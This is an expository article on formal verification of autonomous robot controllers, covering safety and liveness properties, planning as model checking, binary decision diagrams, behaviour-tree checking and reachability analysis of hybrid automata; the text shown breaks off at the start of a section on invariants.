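# Formal verification of autonomous robot controllers: proving safety and detecting likely flaws

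## What it means to verify a robot controller

Formal verification uses mathematics to determine whether a system meets a requirement written in logic. For a robot, the system is the control program and the robot's environment. Engineers usually want the answer before the robot moves.

The everyday alternative is testing: run the robot, or a simulation of it, many times and watch. Testing finds plenty of bugs. But each run follows a single course of events out of an enormous number, and for that reason, as Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, tests and simulations cannot support reliable conclusions about the whole program. A later survey, by Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, gives an idea of what researchers do instead. Of 181 papers from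 2007 to 2024, 130 used model checking, in which a computer examines every reachable state of a mathematical model, and 18 used theorem proving. (Both terms stood in the survey's own search string, so other methods may be more common than these counts suggest.)

### A robot in a corridor

A delivery robot in an office building might collect a letter and drive down a corridor to the room where the letter belongs. The door may be shut when the robot arrives. People leave boxes in the corridor, and the robot must stop before it hits one.

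*Probabilistic Hybrid Action Models for Predicting Concurrent Percept-driven Robot Behavior* (Beetz and Grosskreutz, 2005) describes an office courier robot named RHINO that had to fetch a letter from room A-113, detected with its range sensors that the room was closed, and put the errand aside until the door opened. In another example, the mail for room A-120 has to arrive by 10:30.

The *controller* is the program that turns the robot's sensor readings and goals into actions. To prove anything about it, the verifier writes a *model*, a mathematical description of the controller and its surroundings. A crude model of the corridor robot might record which of ten stretches of corridor the robot occupies, whether the door is open, whether the letter has arrived, and whether a box is absent, just ahead or in contact with the robot. This model has 10 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 120 states, few enough to list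 on a page. A finer model that gives the robot's position and speed as real numbers has infinitely many states.

An *execution* is a complete course of events that the model allows. For example, the robot sets off, reaches the door, finds it shut, waits, goes in when it opens, and makes its delivery. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A *property* is the set of executions that count as acceptable, and the controller has the property if every execution of the model belongs to that set.

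A *behaviour flaw* is an unwanted outcome of running the controller. Collisions are behaviour flaws, but many others are less serious. For the robot RHINO, they included missing the 10:30 deadline and carrying two letters in envelopes of the same colour, because it might mix them up.

### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens in any execution. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Engineers commonly write both in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Two of them are enough here: **G**, "at every moment from now on", and **F**, "now or at some later moment". For the corridor robot:

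- **G** ¬collision: at no moment is the robot in contact with an obstacle.
- **F** delivered: sooner or later the letter reaches its room.

These are about the simplest formulas in the field. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) includes both forms in its library of templates for robot requirements, where they are named "avoid" and "visit".

Alpern and Schneider defined the distinction between safety and liveness formally. In their definitions, σ is an execution, σᵢ is its first i states and β is any continuation. P is a safety property if, whenever σ violates P, there is some i such that σᵢβ violates P for every β. In other words, every violation happens at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies P. Delivering a letter is a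 liveness property because the robot could still deliver it however long it has stood outside the door.

A recording of a crash refutes a safety claim, but no finite recording can refute a liveness claim. Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "The letter arrives eventually" is liveness, but "the letter arrives by 10:30" is safety, because a recording up to 10:30 shows whether the requirement was met. Proving safety involves finding a condition that every step preserves, whereas proving liveness involves finding a quantity that cannot keep shrinking forever, such as the distance left to drive.

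Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In "The robot stays out of the room until the door is open, and the door does open", the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. If a specification leaves out the liveness part, a robot that does nothing may satisfy it. For example, a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies **G** ¬collision.

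Even a short formula can fail to express what its writer meant. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write **F**(kitchen ∧ **F** office), which means "at some moment the robot is in the kitchen, and then or later in the office". That formula also accepts a robot that goes to the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. Adding ¬office **U** kitchen, where **U** means "until", fixes this by requiring the robot to stay out of the office until it has reached the kitchen. Without that addition, a checker could correctly prove that a controller satisfies the formula even though the robot visits the office too early. Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature and distilled them into 22 patterns with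 ready-made formulas, largely to help engineers avoid such mistakes.

### A door that may be open, and a door that is open four times in five

A model can represent the door in two ways. With *nondeterminism*, the door may be open or shut, and the model assigns no probabilities to the two cases, not even equal ones. A property must then hold in both cases. The other way is to attach a *probability*, for instance that the door is open four times in five.

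The choice between a nondeterministic and a probabilistic model can change whether the same robot meets the same requirement. Suppose the robot comes back later whenever it finds the door shut. In the nondeterministic model, **F** delivered does not hold, because one allowed execution has the door shut on every visit forever. A model checker would return that execution as a *counterexample*. Now suppose the door is open with probability 0.8 on each visit, independently of the others. The chance of finding it shut three times in a row is 0.2³, or 0.008, and the chance of finding it shut on every visit approaches zero as the number of visits grows. The execution in which the door is always shut is still in the model but has probability zero, so the letter is delivered with probability one.

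Neither model is wrong, but the nondeterministic one requires less knowledge, because only the probabilistic one needs an estimate of how likely the door is to be open. In a pilotless aircraft project described by Luckcuck and colleagues, small simulations supplied the probabilities for the formal model. RHINO kept its own estimate of the probability that A-113 was open and updated it as evidence came in. Treating visits as independent is a further assumption that can make the results wrong. If the occupant is on holiday, for example, the door will be shut on the next visit too.

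### Three questions about one flaw

Suppose the robot has time for only one visit before 10:30, so it misses the deadline if the door is shut. We can ask about this flaw in three ways.

1. Can it ever happen? Yes. There is an execution in which the door is shut.
2. How probable is it? One in five.
3. Is it more probable than some threshold? With a threshold of 10%, yes. With 50%, no.

Exhaustively checking a finite-state model answers the first question. A variant called planning as model checking uses the same kind of search to find plans that meet their goals. Proofs on hybrid automata, which combine discrete modes with continuous motion, also answer the first question. Probabilistic model checking calculates the answer to the second, and statistical model checking estimates it.

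Beetz and Grosskreutz asked the third question about RHINO's plans. The robot simulated its plan a few times, with chance events drawn at random, and revised the plan if a flaw looked more likely than a threshold θ. They typically set θ at 50% or higher and wanted the robot to ignore flaws less likely than a second threshold, τ, of less than 5%. The corridor robot's one-in-five chance of missing its deadline would fall between the two thresholds, where they assumed that a flaw would not affect performance much.

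A "no" to the first question also answers the other two, but a "yes" does not, since the flaw might occur every week or once in the life of the building. The exact probability answers the third question for any threshold, whereas an answer to the third question shows only whether the probability is above or below one particular threshold.

### What a proof covers

All these answers concern the model. A proof of **G** ¬collision shows that no execution of the model contains a collision. If the model has no glass doors, the proof does not cover collisions with them. Luckcuck and colleagues use the term *reality gap* for the problem that models are never close enough to the real world to ensure that their results carry over.

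Some tools narrow the gap on the software side. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which presents a safety architecture for robots, distinguishes ordinary model checking, which works on an abstract description of the system, from model checking of programs. Java Pathfinder, a tool of the second kind, explores all possible behaviours of the actual Java code, which removes the risk of describing the code wrongly. The corridor still has to be modelled because it isn't software that a tool can run.

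A checking method is *sound* if it never reports that a property holds when some execution of the model violates it, though it may still raise false alarms. For example, a checker might treat the robot as ten centimetres wider than it is. If the wider robot clears every box, so does the real one, but the real robot may also clear a box that the wider one clips. Such a checker is sound but imprecise, and engineers often accept the imprecision because it makes the calculation feasible.

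Drawing random executions is not sound in this sense. If the deadline flaw has a one-in-five chance of appearing on each trip, ten simulated trips will all miss it about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). A sampling method can instead put a known limit on the chance of a wrong verdict. Learned checkers offer weaker guarantees. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of safety in robotic manipulation, describes neural networks that learn to reproduce a formal checker's verdicts with a fraction of the computation. Their reliability depends on how well the training examples covered the situations the robot meets and how closely the network approximates the original checker.

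### Which part of the software?

So far the controller has been a single program, but many robots divide the work among three layers. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), several groups arrived at this design more or less independently around 1990. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) describes a version called 3T. Parts of it ran on robots including one that navigated the hallways and elevators of an office building.

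In the corridor robot, the *planning* layer would work out the order of the deliveries, which can take a while, as the robot keeps moving. The *sequencing* layer chooses a behaviour (follow the wall, go through the doorway, wait) and switches when the door turns out to be shut. The bottom layer, *feedback control*, repeatedly converts sensor readings into motor commands, fast enough to hold a distance from the wall and to brake for a box. Gat uses "controller" only for this bottom layer, a narrower sense than the one used above.

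Each layer suits a different kind of mathematical model. A planner works with discrete facts, such as which room a letter is in, and these fit a finite-state model. According to *Verification of Autonomous Robots*, most of the models that robots use for deliberation, except learned ones, are already amenable to formal verification. Braking depends on distances and speeds, so a proof about it usually needs a model that includes continuous motion. The sequencing layer is hard to model because it runs parallel processes, handles interruptions and reacts to sensor readings. Beetz and Grosskreutz set out to predict this layer's behavior, and to the best of their knowledge, they had the first realistic symbolic models of it.

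Verification methods correspond only loosely to the layers of a robot's software. In *Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots*, Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues applied model checking near the bottom, to the timing of the software that drives the hardware. Their laboratory, LAAS in France, has a long-term objective of verifying everything from the control loops to the planner.

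Checking one layer is not enough. RHINO's navigation plans switched its sonar sensors off in doorways, where their signals interfere with one another. The sonars were also the only sensors at table height, so the robot would hit a table in a doorway even if its collision avoidance responded correctly to every reading it received. A proof about the collision avoidance alone would have to assume that the sonars are on, which depends on the layer above. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) therefore requires engineers to check both the high-level model and the functional layer before a robot is approved.

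Approaches differ in how much of all this they include in the model, a choice that Beetz and Grosskreutz formulated. Their model includes continuous control processes, plans that run in parallel and react to sensor events, the physical effects of actions, and probabilities. Planning as model checking uses a simpler finite-state system, which it can search for a guarantee. The drawback of the richer model, they wrote, is "probably finding behavior flaws rather than proving their absence". They drew the same contrast with the verification of hybrid automata, which aims to prove that a system is safe, while their own method aims only to detect probable flaws with high probability. They also assumed an environment benign enough that a flaw would not lead to disaster.

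## The case for exhaustive checking of a finite-state model

Beetz and Grosskreutz gave up a guarantee to get a richer model. In the late 1990s, Alessandro Cimatti, Fausto Giunchiglia, Marco Roveri, Paolo Traverso and colleagues in Trento, Italy, had instead kept their models finite so that a computer could search them completely and produce plans that cannot fail within the model.

Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998) pointed out in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* that a robot may not know exactly what state the world is in or what its actions will do, and that things may change on their own. So they looked for plans that work whatever happens, rather than estimating how likely each surprise was, and used the search inside a model checker to find them. Giunchiglia and Traverso (2000) wrote an introduction to the approach, *Planning as model checking*, and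 it has gone by that name since.

### Planning as a search through a graph

The model is a *transition system*, a graph whose points are states and whose arrows are actions. In *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti and Roveri (2011) build it from a finite list of facts that can be true or false, such as "the door is open". Each state is defined by which facts are true. A relation R defines the arrows, where R(s, a, s′) holds if doing action a in state s can lead to state s′. An action is nondeterministic in s if R allows more than one s′. A planning problem also specifies the states in which the robot may start and the states that count as the goal.

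Model checkers already search graphs like this one, so the simplest way to plan is to use one. You give the checker the false claim that the robot never reaches the goal, and the actions in the counterexample it returns are a plan. Berardi and De Giacomo, in *Planning Via Model Checking*, tried this on problems from planning competitions, including one where a robot with two hands had to carry 22 balls from one room to another. The model checker SMV found a plan of 65 actions in 1,528 seconds, while FF, a purpose-built planner, found one of the same length in 0.05 seconds.

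So speed on ordinary problems is not the reason to use this method. Using a counterexample as a plan is also unreliable when actions are nondeterministic, because the counterexample is only a single execution. The door may have opened in that execution, but a robot that repeats the same actions may find it shut.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

If outcomes vary, a fixed list of actions is usually not enough. The plan becomes a table that gives an action for each state the robot might find itself in. The robot observes the state, looks up the action, carries it out and looks again. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish plans by how much they promise:

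- A *weak plan* has a chance of success: at least one of its executions reaches the goal.
- A *strong plan* reaches the goal in every execution, within a bounded number of steps.
- A *strong cyclic plan* may repeat itself, but wherever it has led the robot so far, some continuation still reaches the goal.

*Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) expressed these ideas in temporal logic. The operators **G** and **F** from the previous section describe one execution at a time, so computation tree logic (CTL) puts a letter in front of them: **A** for "in every execution from here" and **E** for "in at least one". If we treat the robot as staying at the goal once it arrives, a weak plan satisfies **EF** goal, and a strong plan satisfies **AF** goal. A strong cyclic plan satisfies **AG EF** goal, which means the goal always remains reachable.

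"Push the door until it opens" is a typical strong cyclic plan. It succeeds only if execution eventually leaves any loop that has a possible exit, an assumption Cimatti (1998) states explicitly in *Automatic OBDD-Based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains*. The assumption holds for a door that is open four times in five, but not for one that stays shut while the occupant is on holiday.

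### Working backwards from the goal

The algorithm that finds strong plans is short enough to run by hand. Take a robot with four positions: the start S, a door D, a side hall H and the goal G. From S it can walk to D or H, and from H it can walk to G. At D it can push, and then it either gets through to G or stays at D.

The search starts with the goal and repeatedly adds the *strong preimage* of the set it has so far. For a set V, this is

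SPre(V) = {s : some action is possible in s, and all its outcomes lie in V}.

| Step | State added | Reason | Strong set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | G | It is the goal | {G} |
| 1 | H | Walking on from H always ends at G | {G, H} |
| 2 | S | Taking the detour always ends at H | {G, H, S} |
| 3 | none | Pushing at D may leave the robot at D | {G, H, S} |

At step 3 the set stops growing, reaching a *fixed point*. The start is in the set, so a strong plan exists. The algorithm has already recorded this plan, which is to walk from S to H and then from H to G. D fails the test at every step because pushing can lead back to D, which is not in the set.

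The search also proves whether a strong plan exists. It adds a state to the set only if some action there has all its possible outcomes already in the set, so the robot gets closer to the goal at every step. If a state is still outside when the set stops growing, every action there has at least one outcome that is also outside, or the search would have added the state. Bad luck can therefore keep the robot out forever, and no strong plan exists from that state. Cimatti and colleagues therefore describe their procedure as correct and complete. It is also optimal, in that the plan it returns has the shortest possible worst case, because the search works outwards from the goal one step at a time.

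If the side hall is bricked up, the search begins with {G}, finds no state with an action that is sure to end there, and stops, so no strong plan exists. The strong cyclic algorithm described in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (Jensen and Veloso, 2011) continues from this point by looking for states with an action that *might* lead into the set, and finds D. It then discards any new state that has an outcome outside both the old set and the new states. Pushing leads to G or back to D, so D stays and the set becomes {G, D}. Walking from S always leads to D, so S is added next. The resulting plan is to walk to the door and push until it opens.

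If a push could also jam the lock permanently, one outcome would lead to a state with no way out, so the algorithm would discard D and only a weak plan would be left.

Jensen and Veloso also noticed that the algorithm is pessimistic, because it always prefers a strong plan if there is one. The robot would take the side hall even if that route were a hundred moves long and the door nearly always opened at the first push. Some problems have no plan that guarantees success. In one of their examples, a robot has to lift a block, but a baby may hit the robot and break it at any moment. No strong or strong cyclic plan exists, yet the robot should obviously start lifting. For such cases, their planner has an "optimistic" setting, which returns a plan that could succeed but isn't guaranteed to.

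### Storing very large sets of states

A four-state model fits in a table, but real models run into *state explosion*, where every true-or-false fact you add doubles the number of possible states. The corridor robot of the previous section had 120 states, so five such robots have about 25 billion combinations of states.

*Binary decision diagrams*, or BDDs, made the approach practical by representing whole sets of states without listing their members. A BDD is a graph in which each node tests one fact about a state. You start at the top and take one branch if the fact is true and the other if it is false, until you reach a final "yes" or "no". The diagram represents the set of all states that end at "yes". Merging nodes that test the same fact and have the same branches below them, and deleting any node whose two branches lead to the same place, keeps the diagram small.

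The size of a set's diagram then depends little on the number of states in the set. Twenty facts give 1,048,576 states. The set of states in which the door is open has 524,288 members, but its diagram has only one test, because the other 19 facts make no difference.

The search works directly on these diagrams. If x stands for the facts now and x′ for the facts after the action a, then the formula

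∀x′ (R(x, a, x′) → V(x′)) ∧ Applicable(x, a)

describes every pair of a state and an action that is sure to land in V. The computer works out the whole set in one operation, so a step of the backward search costs about the same whether it adds ten states or ten million, as long as the diagrams stay small.

The diagrams do not always stay small. Jensen and Veloso give the example (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ (x₂ ∧ y₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ y₃). As pairs are added, the diagram grows in proportion to their number if it tests each x next to its partner y, but exponentially if it tests all the x's first, because it then needs a separate node for each combination of x values. Finding the best order is a hard problem, although placing related facts together often works well. Cimatti and Roveri add that some sets have an exponentially large diagram in any order.

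The method had succeeded in hardware design when the diagrams stayed small. In *NUSMV*, which introduced a widely used model checker of this kind, Cimatti, Clarke and colleagues mention systems with more than 10²⁰ states. They also list design errors that symbolic model checking had found, including several in an IEEE standard for keeping processors' copies of shared memory consistent.

### Planning without sensors

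The table-shaped plans above assume that the robot can always tell which state it is in. *Conformant planning* drops that assumption and requires a fixed sequence of actions that works without sensing. In the four-position example, the detour is a conformant plan, but pushing until the door opens is not, because the robot has to sense when the door has opened.

A planner for a blind robot keeps track of a *belief state*, the set of all states the robot might be in. Cimatti and Roveri illustrate this with an old puzzle. One of two packages contains a bomb. Dunking that package in a toilet disarms the bomb, but any dunk may clog the toilet, and a clogged toilet has to be flushed before the next dunk. You don't know which package holds the bomb or whether the toilet starts out clogged, and you want to end with the bomb disarmed and the toilet unclogged.

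The solution is to flush, dunk the first package, flush, dunk the second, and flush again. There are four possible states at the start. The first flush cuts them to two, since the toilet is now clear. Each dunk then brings the number back up to four, and the flush after it cuts it to two again. Two possible states remain at the end because you never find out where the bomb was, but both are goal states.

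The planner finds such sequences by searching backwards through belief states, and it returns either a shortest plan or a proof that none exists. The number of possible belief states is a problem because each one is a set of states, and n facts give 2ⁿ states but 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets. Ten facts give 1,024 states and roughly 10³⁰⁸ sets.

*Partial observability* is the case between full observability and none, where the robot can sense some facts but not others. Its plans have to branch on what it senses and keep track of what it doesn't. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) established how hard this problem is, completing a classification to which Bylander (1994), Littman (1997) and Haslum and Jonsson (2000) had contributed the other entries. Each entry gives the difficulty of deciding whether a plan that is certain to succeed exists.

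| Planning problem | Complexity class | Worst-case cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known start, predictable actions | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory | Bylander |
| Unpredictable actions, full observation | EXP-complete | Exponential time | Littman |
| Unpredictable actions or unknown start, no observation | EXPSPACE-complete | Exponential memory | Haslum and Jonsson |
| Unpredictable actions, partial observation | 2-EXP-complete | Doubly exponential time | Rintanen |

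"Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class. The time or memory needed is measured relative to the length of the problem's description, which can be very short compared with the number of states.

Adding probabilities to the model can make planning even harder. Suppose a blind robot needs a plan that succeeds with a probability of at least 90%. Rintanen cites a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a plan exists. With probabilities, a belief is a probability distribution over states, and there are infinitely many of these. If the plan must be certain to succeed, the exact probabilities don't matter and the number of beliefs is finite again. This is a good argument for leaving probabilities out, at least for a robot that needs certainty and can get it.

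### Checking a controller that already exists

So far the computer has written the plan, using a search that ensures the plan is correct. Engineers write most robot controllers by hand, but a model checker can still help with these. The model now contains the controller as written, and only the surroundings can vary.

Many engineers write the task logic of a robot as a *behaviour tree*. The robot runs through the tree from the root at regular intervals, called ticks. The leaves test conditions ("is there a box ahead?") or perform actions ("stop"), and each reports success, failure or "still running". The inner nodes determine what runs next. A *sequence* runs its children in order until one fails, and a *selector* runs them in order until one succeeds. For the corridor robot, a selector might first run the sequence "box ahead, then stop" and drive on only if that fails.

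*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates behaviour trees into the input language of nuXmv, a successor to NuSMV. The user describes the tree, its environment and the requirements in one file. For each requirement, nuXmv either confirms that it holds or returns a counterexample. The tool can also generate Python code for a robot from the same file, and the group has run trees checked this way on underwater vehicles and quadcopters.

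The obvious translation would give the model one step for every node the robot visits. BehaVerify compresses a whole tick into a single step, which reduces two ticks of a small example tree from 15 steps to 2. Serbinowska and colleagues tested both translations on a family of artificial trees, with a limit of five minutes per check. At 263 nodes, checking a CTL requirement took 53 seconds with the obvious translation and 0.11 seconds with the compressed one. At 519 nodes, the obvious translation ran out of time. With the compressed translation, the check on the largest tree, which had 2,055 nodes, took 2.24 seconds, although checking a requirement in linear temporal logic on the same tree took 154 seconds.

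Those node counts are a poor measure of how hard the trees are to check. In the compressed model a state contains only the values of the variables, so the number of states depends on the variables and their ranges. The tree with 2,055 nodes has 8,200 states. A more realistic tree for a drone, with a little over 30 nodes, has about 7.5 million reachable states, because the drone moves around in a three-dimensional grid. Checking that it stays within its height limits took 87 seconds. After the researchers rewrote the tree to keep its memory in shared variables, it had about 95,000 reachable states and the check took half a second.

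The drone also had a bug. It was supposed to land if its battery fell to a critical level, but it failed to do so if it was already responding to a low battery. This happened because some nodes resumed what they had been doing on the previous tick, and one of them could skip the battery check. Serbinowska and colleagues had rebuilt this tree, as closely as their tool allowed, from an example published with another verification tool, BT2Fiacre. The flaw had gone unnoticed there because nobody had written down the landing requirement, and a search of every state checks only the properties that someone has specified.

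Another experiment put neural networks inside the tree. Two networks steered a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. One got all of its training examples right and the other got 99.95% right. The tool ran each network on all 10,000 combinations of position and destination and copied the outputs into the model as a table, so the results are exact for these networks. Neither network could steer the drone into an obstacle, but only the network with the perfect training score always got it to a reachable destination. In the counterexample for the other network, the drone stopped short of its destination and kept choosing a useless move. This failure would have been hard to find by testing the network alone, because it occurs only in the loop between the network and the drone's position.

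### Five robots on a grid

Exhaustive search is harder when several robots share a space, because their movements can interleave in many ways. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) modelled five robots crossing each other's paths on a 50 × 50 grid. They also wrote matching code for ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, and ran it in simulation.

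With three combinations of speeds and waiting times, the checker searched the entire model and found no collision. These searches covered 15,747 to 20,554 states, and one with 19,264 states took about half a second. With three other combinations, the checker found a collision after 1,740 to 6,816 states. These searches covered fewer states because the checker stops at the first collision, but it must visit every state to rule one out.

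Simulations matched these results. Each combination ran five times. The safe ones never produced a collision, and the unsafe ones produced collisions in two, three and five runs. Exhaustive search is useful in cases like the one with two failures, because someone who saw only the three good runs would have called that configuration safe. Even five clean runs would not rule out a rarer collision.

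With ten robots, on a larger grid but with paths of similar length, the checker generated 434,615 states. With more robots or longer paths, it used all the memory of a 16 GB laptop. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to their decision to store each robot's full planned path in the state, which they think a different design could avoid.

### What the finite model leaves out

A robot moves continuously, but a finite model can represent only discrete states. Goel and Barber (1999), in *OBDD-Based Planning with Real-Valued Variables in Non-Deterministic Environments*, described the resulting trade-off. The modeller can replace positions with facts such as "on the table", which loses the exact position, or list every position separately, which brings back state explosion.

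The models simplify time in a similar way. Jensen and Veloso assume that all actions take the same fixed time. BehaVerify treats every node in the tree as responding instantly and the world as changing only between ticks. You can express a deadline by counting ticks, but you can't directly specify that one action takes longer than another. Trinh and colleagues chose a modelling language with explicit delays for this reason.

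The model also leaves out probabilities, so a door that sticks once a year counts the same as one that sticks every morning. A strong plan is a table of states and actions. It doesn't describe the program that carries it out, which on RHINO ran several processes at once and let them interrupt one another. BehaVerify does include program logic, but it runs "parallel" branches one after another, as the software library on its robots does.

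Defenders of finite models reply that a model can safely leave things out if it still allows everything the real robot can do, even if it allows more. Any safety property that holds in the model then also holds for the robot. For example, if you don't know how often a door sticks, a nondeterministic model in which it may stick at any time covers every possibility.

Trinh and colleagues spell out what this takes in their case. Their robots are 40 cm square and their grid cells 25.5 cm wide, and they set three conditions:

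- A cell must be narrower than the robot's length divided by √2, here 28.3 cm, so that two robots cannot collide unnoticed between one cell and the next.
- A robot must stop for obstacles at a distance greater than the width of a cell. They used 30 cm.
- Crossing a cell must take more than two scans of the laser sensor. With a scan every 0.1 seconds, this limits the speed to 1.275 metres per second.

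If all three conditions hold, they argue, every movement of the real system has a counterpart in the model, so if the model has no collisions, the real system has none either. This is the right kind of argument because it turns a vague worry about realism into numbers an engineer can check. But they supported it with spot checks and simulations, leaving a formal proof for later, and the "real system" was itself a simulation.

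A model that allows too much produces false alarms. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, found this problem in the way researchers check *planning domains*, the descriptions of possible actions from which a planner builds its plans. Their example is a domain for cave divers, who must never be underwater without oxygen. A model checker reports this domain as unsafe because it allows a diver to prepare one tank, enter the water, swim into the cave and use up the oxygen. But no sound planner would produce this sequence, because the goal is to take a photograph and return to the surface, and the sequence does neither.

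Such alarms can do harm. An engineer might "fix" the domain by forbidding actions that good plans need, or lose a real flaw among the spurious ones. Shrinah and Eder therefore change the question. If p is the safety property and g the goal, they ask the checker to prove

¬(**F** ¬p ∧ **F** g),

which says that no execution both breaks the safety rule and reaches the goal. They also block every action once the goal is reached, since a planner would stop there. With both changes, the model checker Spin searched the divers' domain exhaustively and found no counterexample.

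The new verdict is narrower than the old one because it covers only one goal and one starting state, and it assumes a planner that adds no pointless detours. If a robot gets a new goal halfway through its task, someone has to run the check again from the robot's current state.

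## The case for proving continuous motion safe with hybrid automata

Trinh and colleagues had to limit their robots to 1.275 metres per second so that a grid of cells could represent real movement. Other researchers include continuous motion in the model itself. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues developed hybrid automata for this purpose in the early 1990s, and André Platzer later designed a logic for proving theorems about such systems. They argue that a robot does damage by moving. Whether it hits a box depends on its speed, brakes and reaction time, so a proof that leaves these out holds only if someone else has got them right.

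*Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) lists cruise control, surgical robots and obstacle avoidance for ground robots among the systems that need such proofs. It also mentions that a method that can verify the continuous part of a hybrid system can verify the discrete part just as well, which is a theoretical reason to concentrate on motion.

### The corridor robot as a hybrid automaton

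A *hybrid automaton* is a finite graph with differential equations attached to its nodes. It has these parts:

- a finite set of *modes*, joined by edges, and a finite set of real-valued variables;
- for each mode, a *flow*, which fixes how fast the variables change, and a *domain*, a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays in the mode;
- for each edge, a *guard*, which says when the automaton may jump to the next mode, and a *reset*, which gives the variables their values after the jump;
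- a set of initial states and, for safety questions, a set of unsafe states.

Most papers call a mode's domain its "invariant". This differs from the invariant in a proof, which is a condition that no step or motion can break.

Doyen and colleagues require all these conditions to be polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, so that a computer can read them and test whether a state satisfies them. Some definitions allow arbitrary sets, including sets such as the Mandelbrot set, for which no program can decide which points belong. If that were the set of initial states, a checker might find a state that leads to a crash but be unable to determine whether the robot can start there.

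For the corridor robot, let d be the free distance to the box ahead, v the speed, and t the time since the controller last decided to drive on. The robot accelerates at A, brakes at b, and takes at most ε seconds between decisions. We have yet to work out S(v), the free distance the robot needs at speed v before it may accelerate.

| Mode | Flow | Domain | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | d′ = −v, v′ = A, t′ = 1 | t ≤ ε | To Brake at any time; to Drive again if d ≥ S(v), with t reset to 0 |
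| Brake | d′ = −v, v′ = −b | v ≥ 0 | To Drive if d ≥ S(v), with t reset to 0; to Stand if v = 0 |
| Stand | d′ = 0, v′ = 0 | None | To Drive if d ≥ S(v), with t reset to 0 |

An execution alternates between flowing and jumping. The robot might start from Stand with three metres free, accelerate for a tenth of a second, and accelerate again because d ≥ S(v) still holds. At some point this guard fails, so the jump to accelerate is no longer permitted. The domain ends when t reaches ε, which forces a jump, and the robot has to brake. The automaton is safe if no execution reaches a state where d < 0.

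### Following every execution at once

*Reachability analysis* works like a simulation, except that it follows whole sets of states at once. It begins with the initial states R₀ and repeats

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ PostC(Rᵢ) ∪ PostD(Rᵢ),

where PostC gives every state that the robot can reach by moving and PostD every state that it can reach by a jump. If a round adds nothing, the calculation has found the reachable set, and the automaton is safe if that set contains no unsafe state. The calculation may never stop, though. An automaton that counts its own jumps enters a new state in every round. Tools therefore often limit the number of jumps or the length of time.

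PostC is the hard part to compute. Tools can compute it exactly if the rates of change don't depend on the current state, but even a braking robot doesn't meet that condition, because d changes at a rate that depends on v. For most systems, tools compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and may contain others.

If the robot brakes from 1 m/s at 2 m/s², it stops after half a second, having travelled 0.25 m. A very simple tool could estimate that distance by dividing the half second into short steps and assuming that the robot moves at each step's highest speed for the whole step.

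| Length of step | Number of steps | Computed stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5 | 0.300 m |
| 0.05 s | 10 | 0.275 m |
| 0.01 s | 50 | 0.255 m |

If a box stands 27 cm ahead, the first two calculations raise a false alarm and the third proves the robot safe. None of them can miss a collision. The excess shrinks in proportion to the step length, as it does in the method that Doyen and colleagues describe for linear systems.

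That method handles flows of the form x′ = Mx + u, where x is the list of variables, M a matrix and u a disturbance that may vary within known limits. It first builds a set Ω₀ that covers everything the system can do in the first δ seconds. To do this, it takes the initial states and the states they lead to after δ seconds, fills in the space between, and inflates the result enough to allow for curved paths. It then pushes this set forward, one step at a time:

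Ωₖ₊₁ = e^(Mδ) Ωₖ ⊕ Ψ.

The matrix e^(Mδ) moves each state forward by δ seconds. The set Ψ contains every change the disturbance can cause in that time, and ⊕ adds every point of one set to every point of the other.

The sets get more complicated with every step, so the tool keeps replacing them with simpler ones, and the errors can compound. If a square set turns by 45° in each step, the smallest upright box around it after the first step is √2 times as wide as the square. If the tool then turns that box and puts a new upright box around it, the width grows by a factor of √2 again. After eight steps the real set is back where it started, but the computed one is 16 times as wide. Numerical analysts call this the *wrapping effect*. For linear flows, the tool can avoid it by turning the original square each time and boxing only the result. The box is then never more than √2 times as wide as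 the square.

Many tools use *zonotopes*, symmetric shapes defined by a centre and a list of vectors. To move a zonotope forward, the tool multiplies the centre and each vector by a matrix. To add two zonotopes, it adds their centres and joins their lists. Both operations take little computation, even in high dimensions. But the part of a zonotope that satisfies a guard is generally not a zonotope, so the tool has to approximate it and loses accuracy at each jump. This is a problem for robots because they change modes often.

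### Finding a condition that motion cannot break

The other way to prove safety is to find a condition that holds at the start, remains true through every jump and every continuous motion, and rules out a collision. This avoids computing the reachable set.

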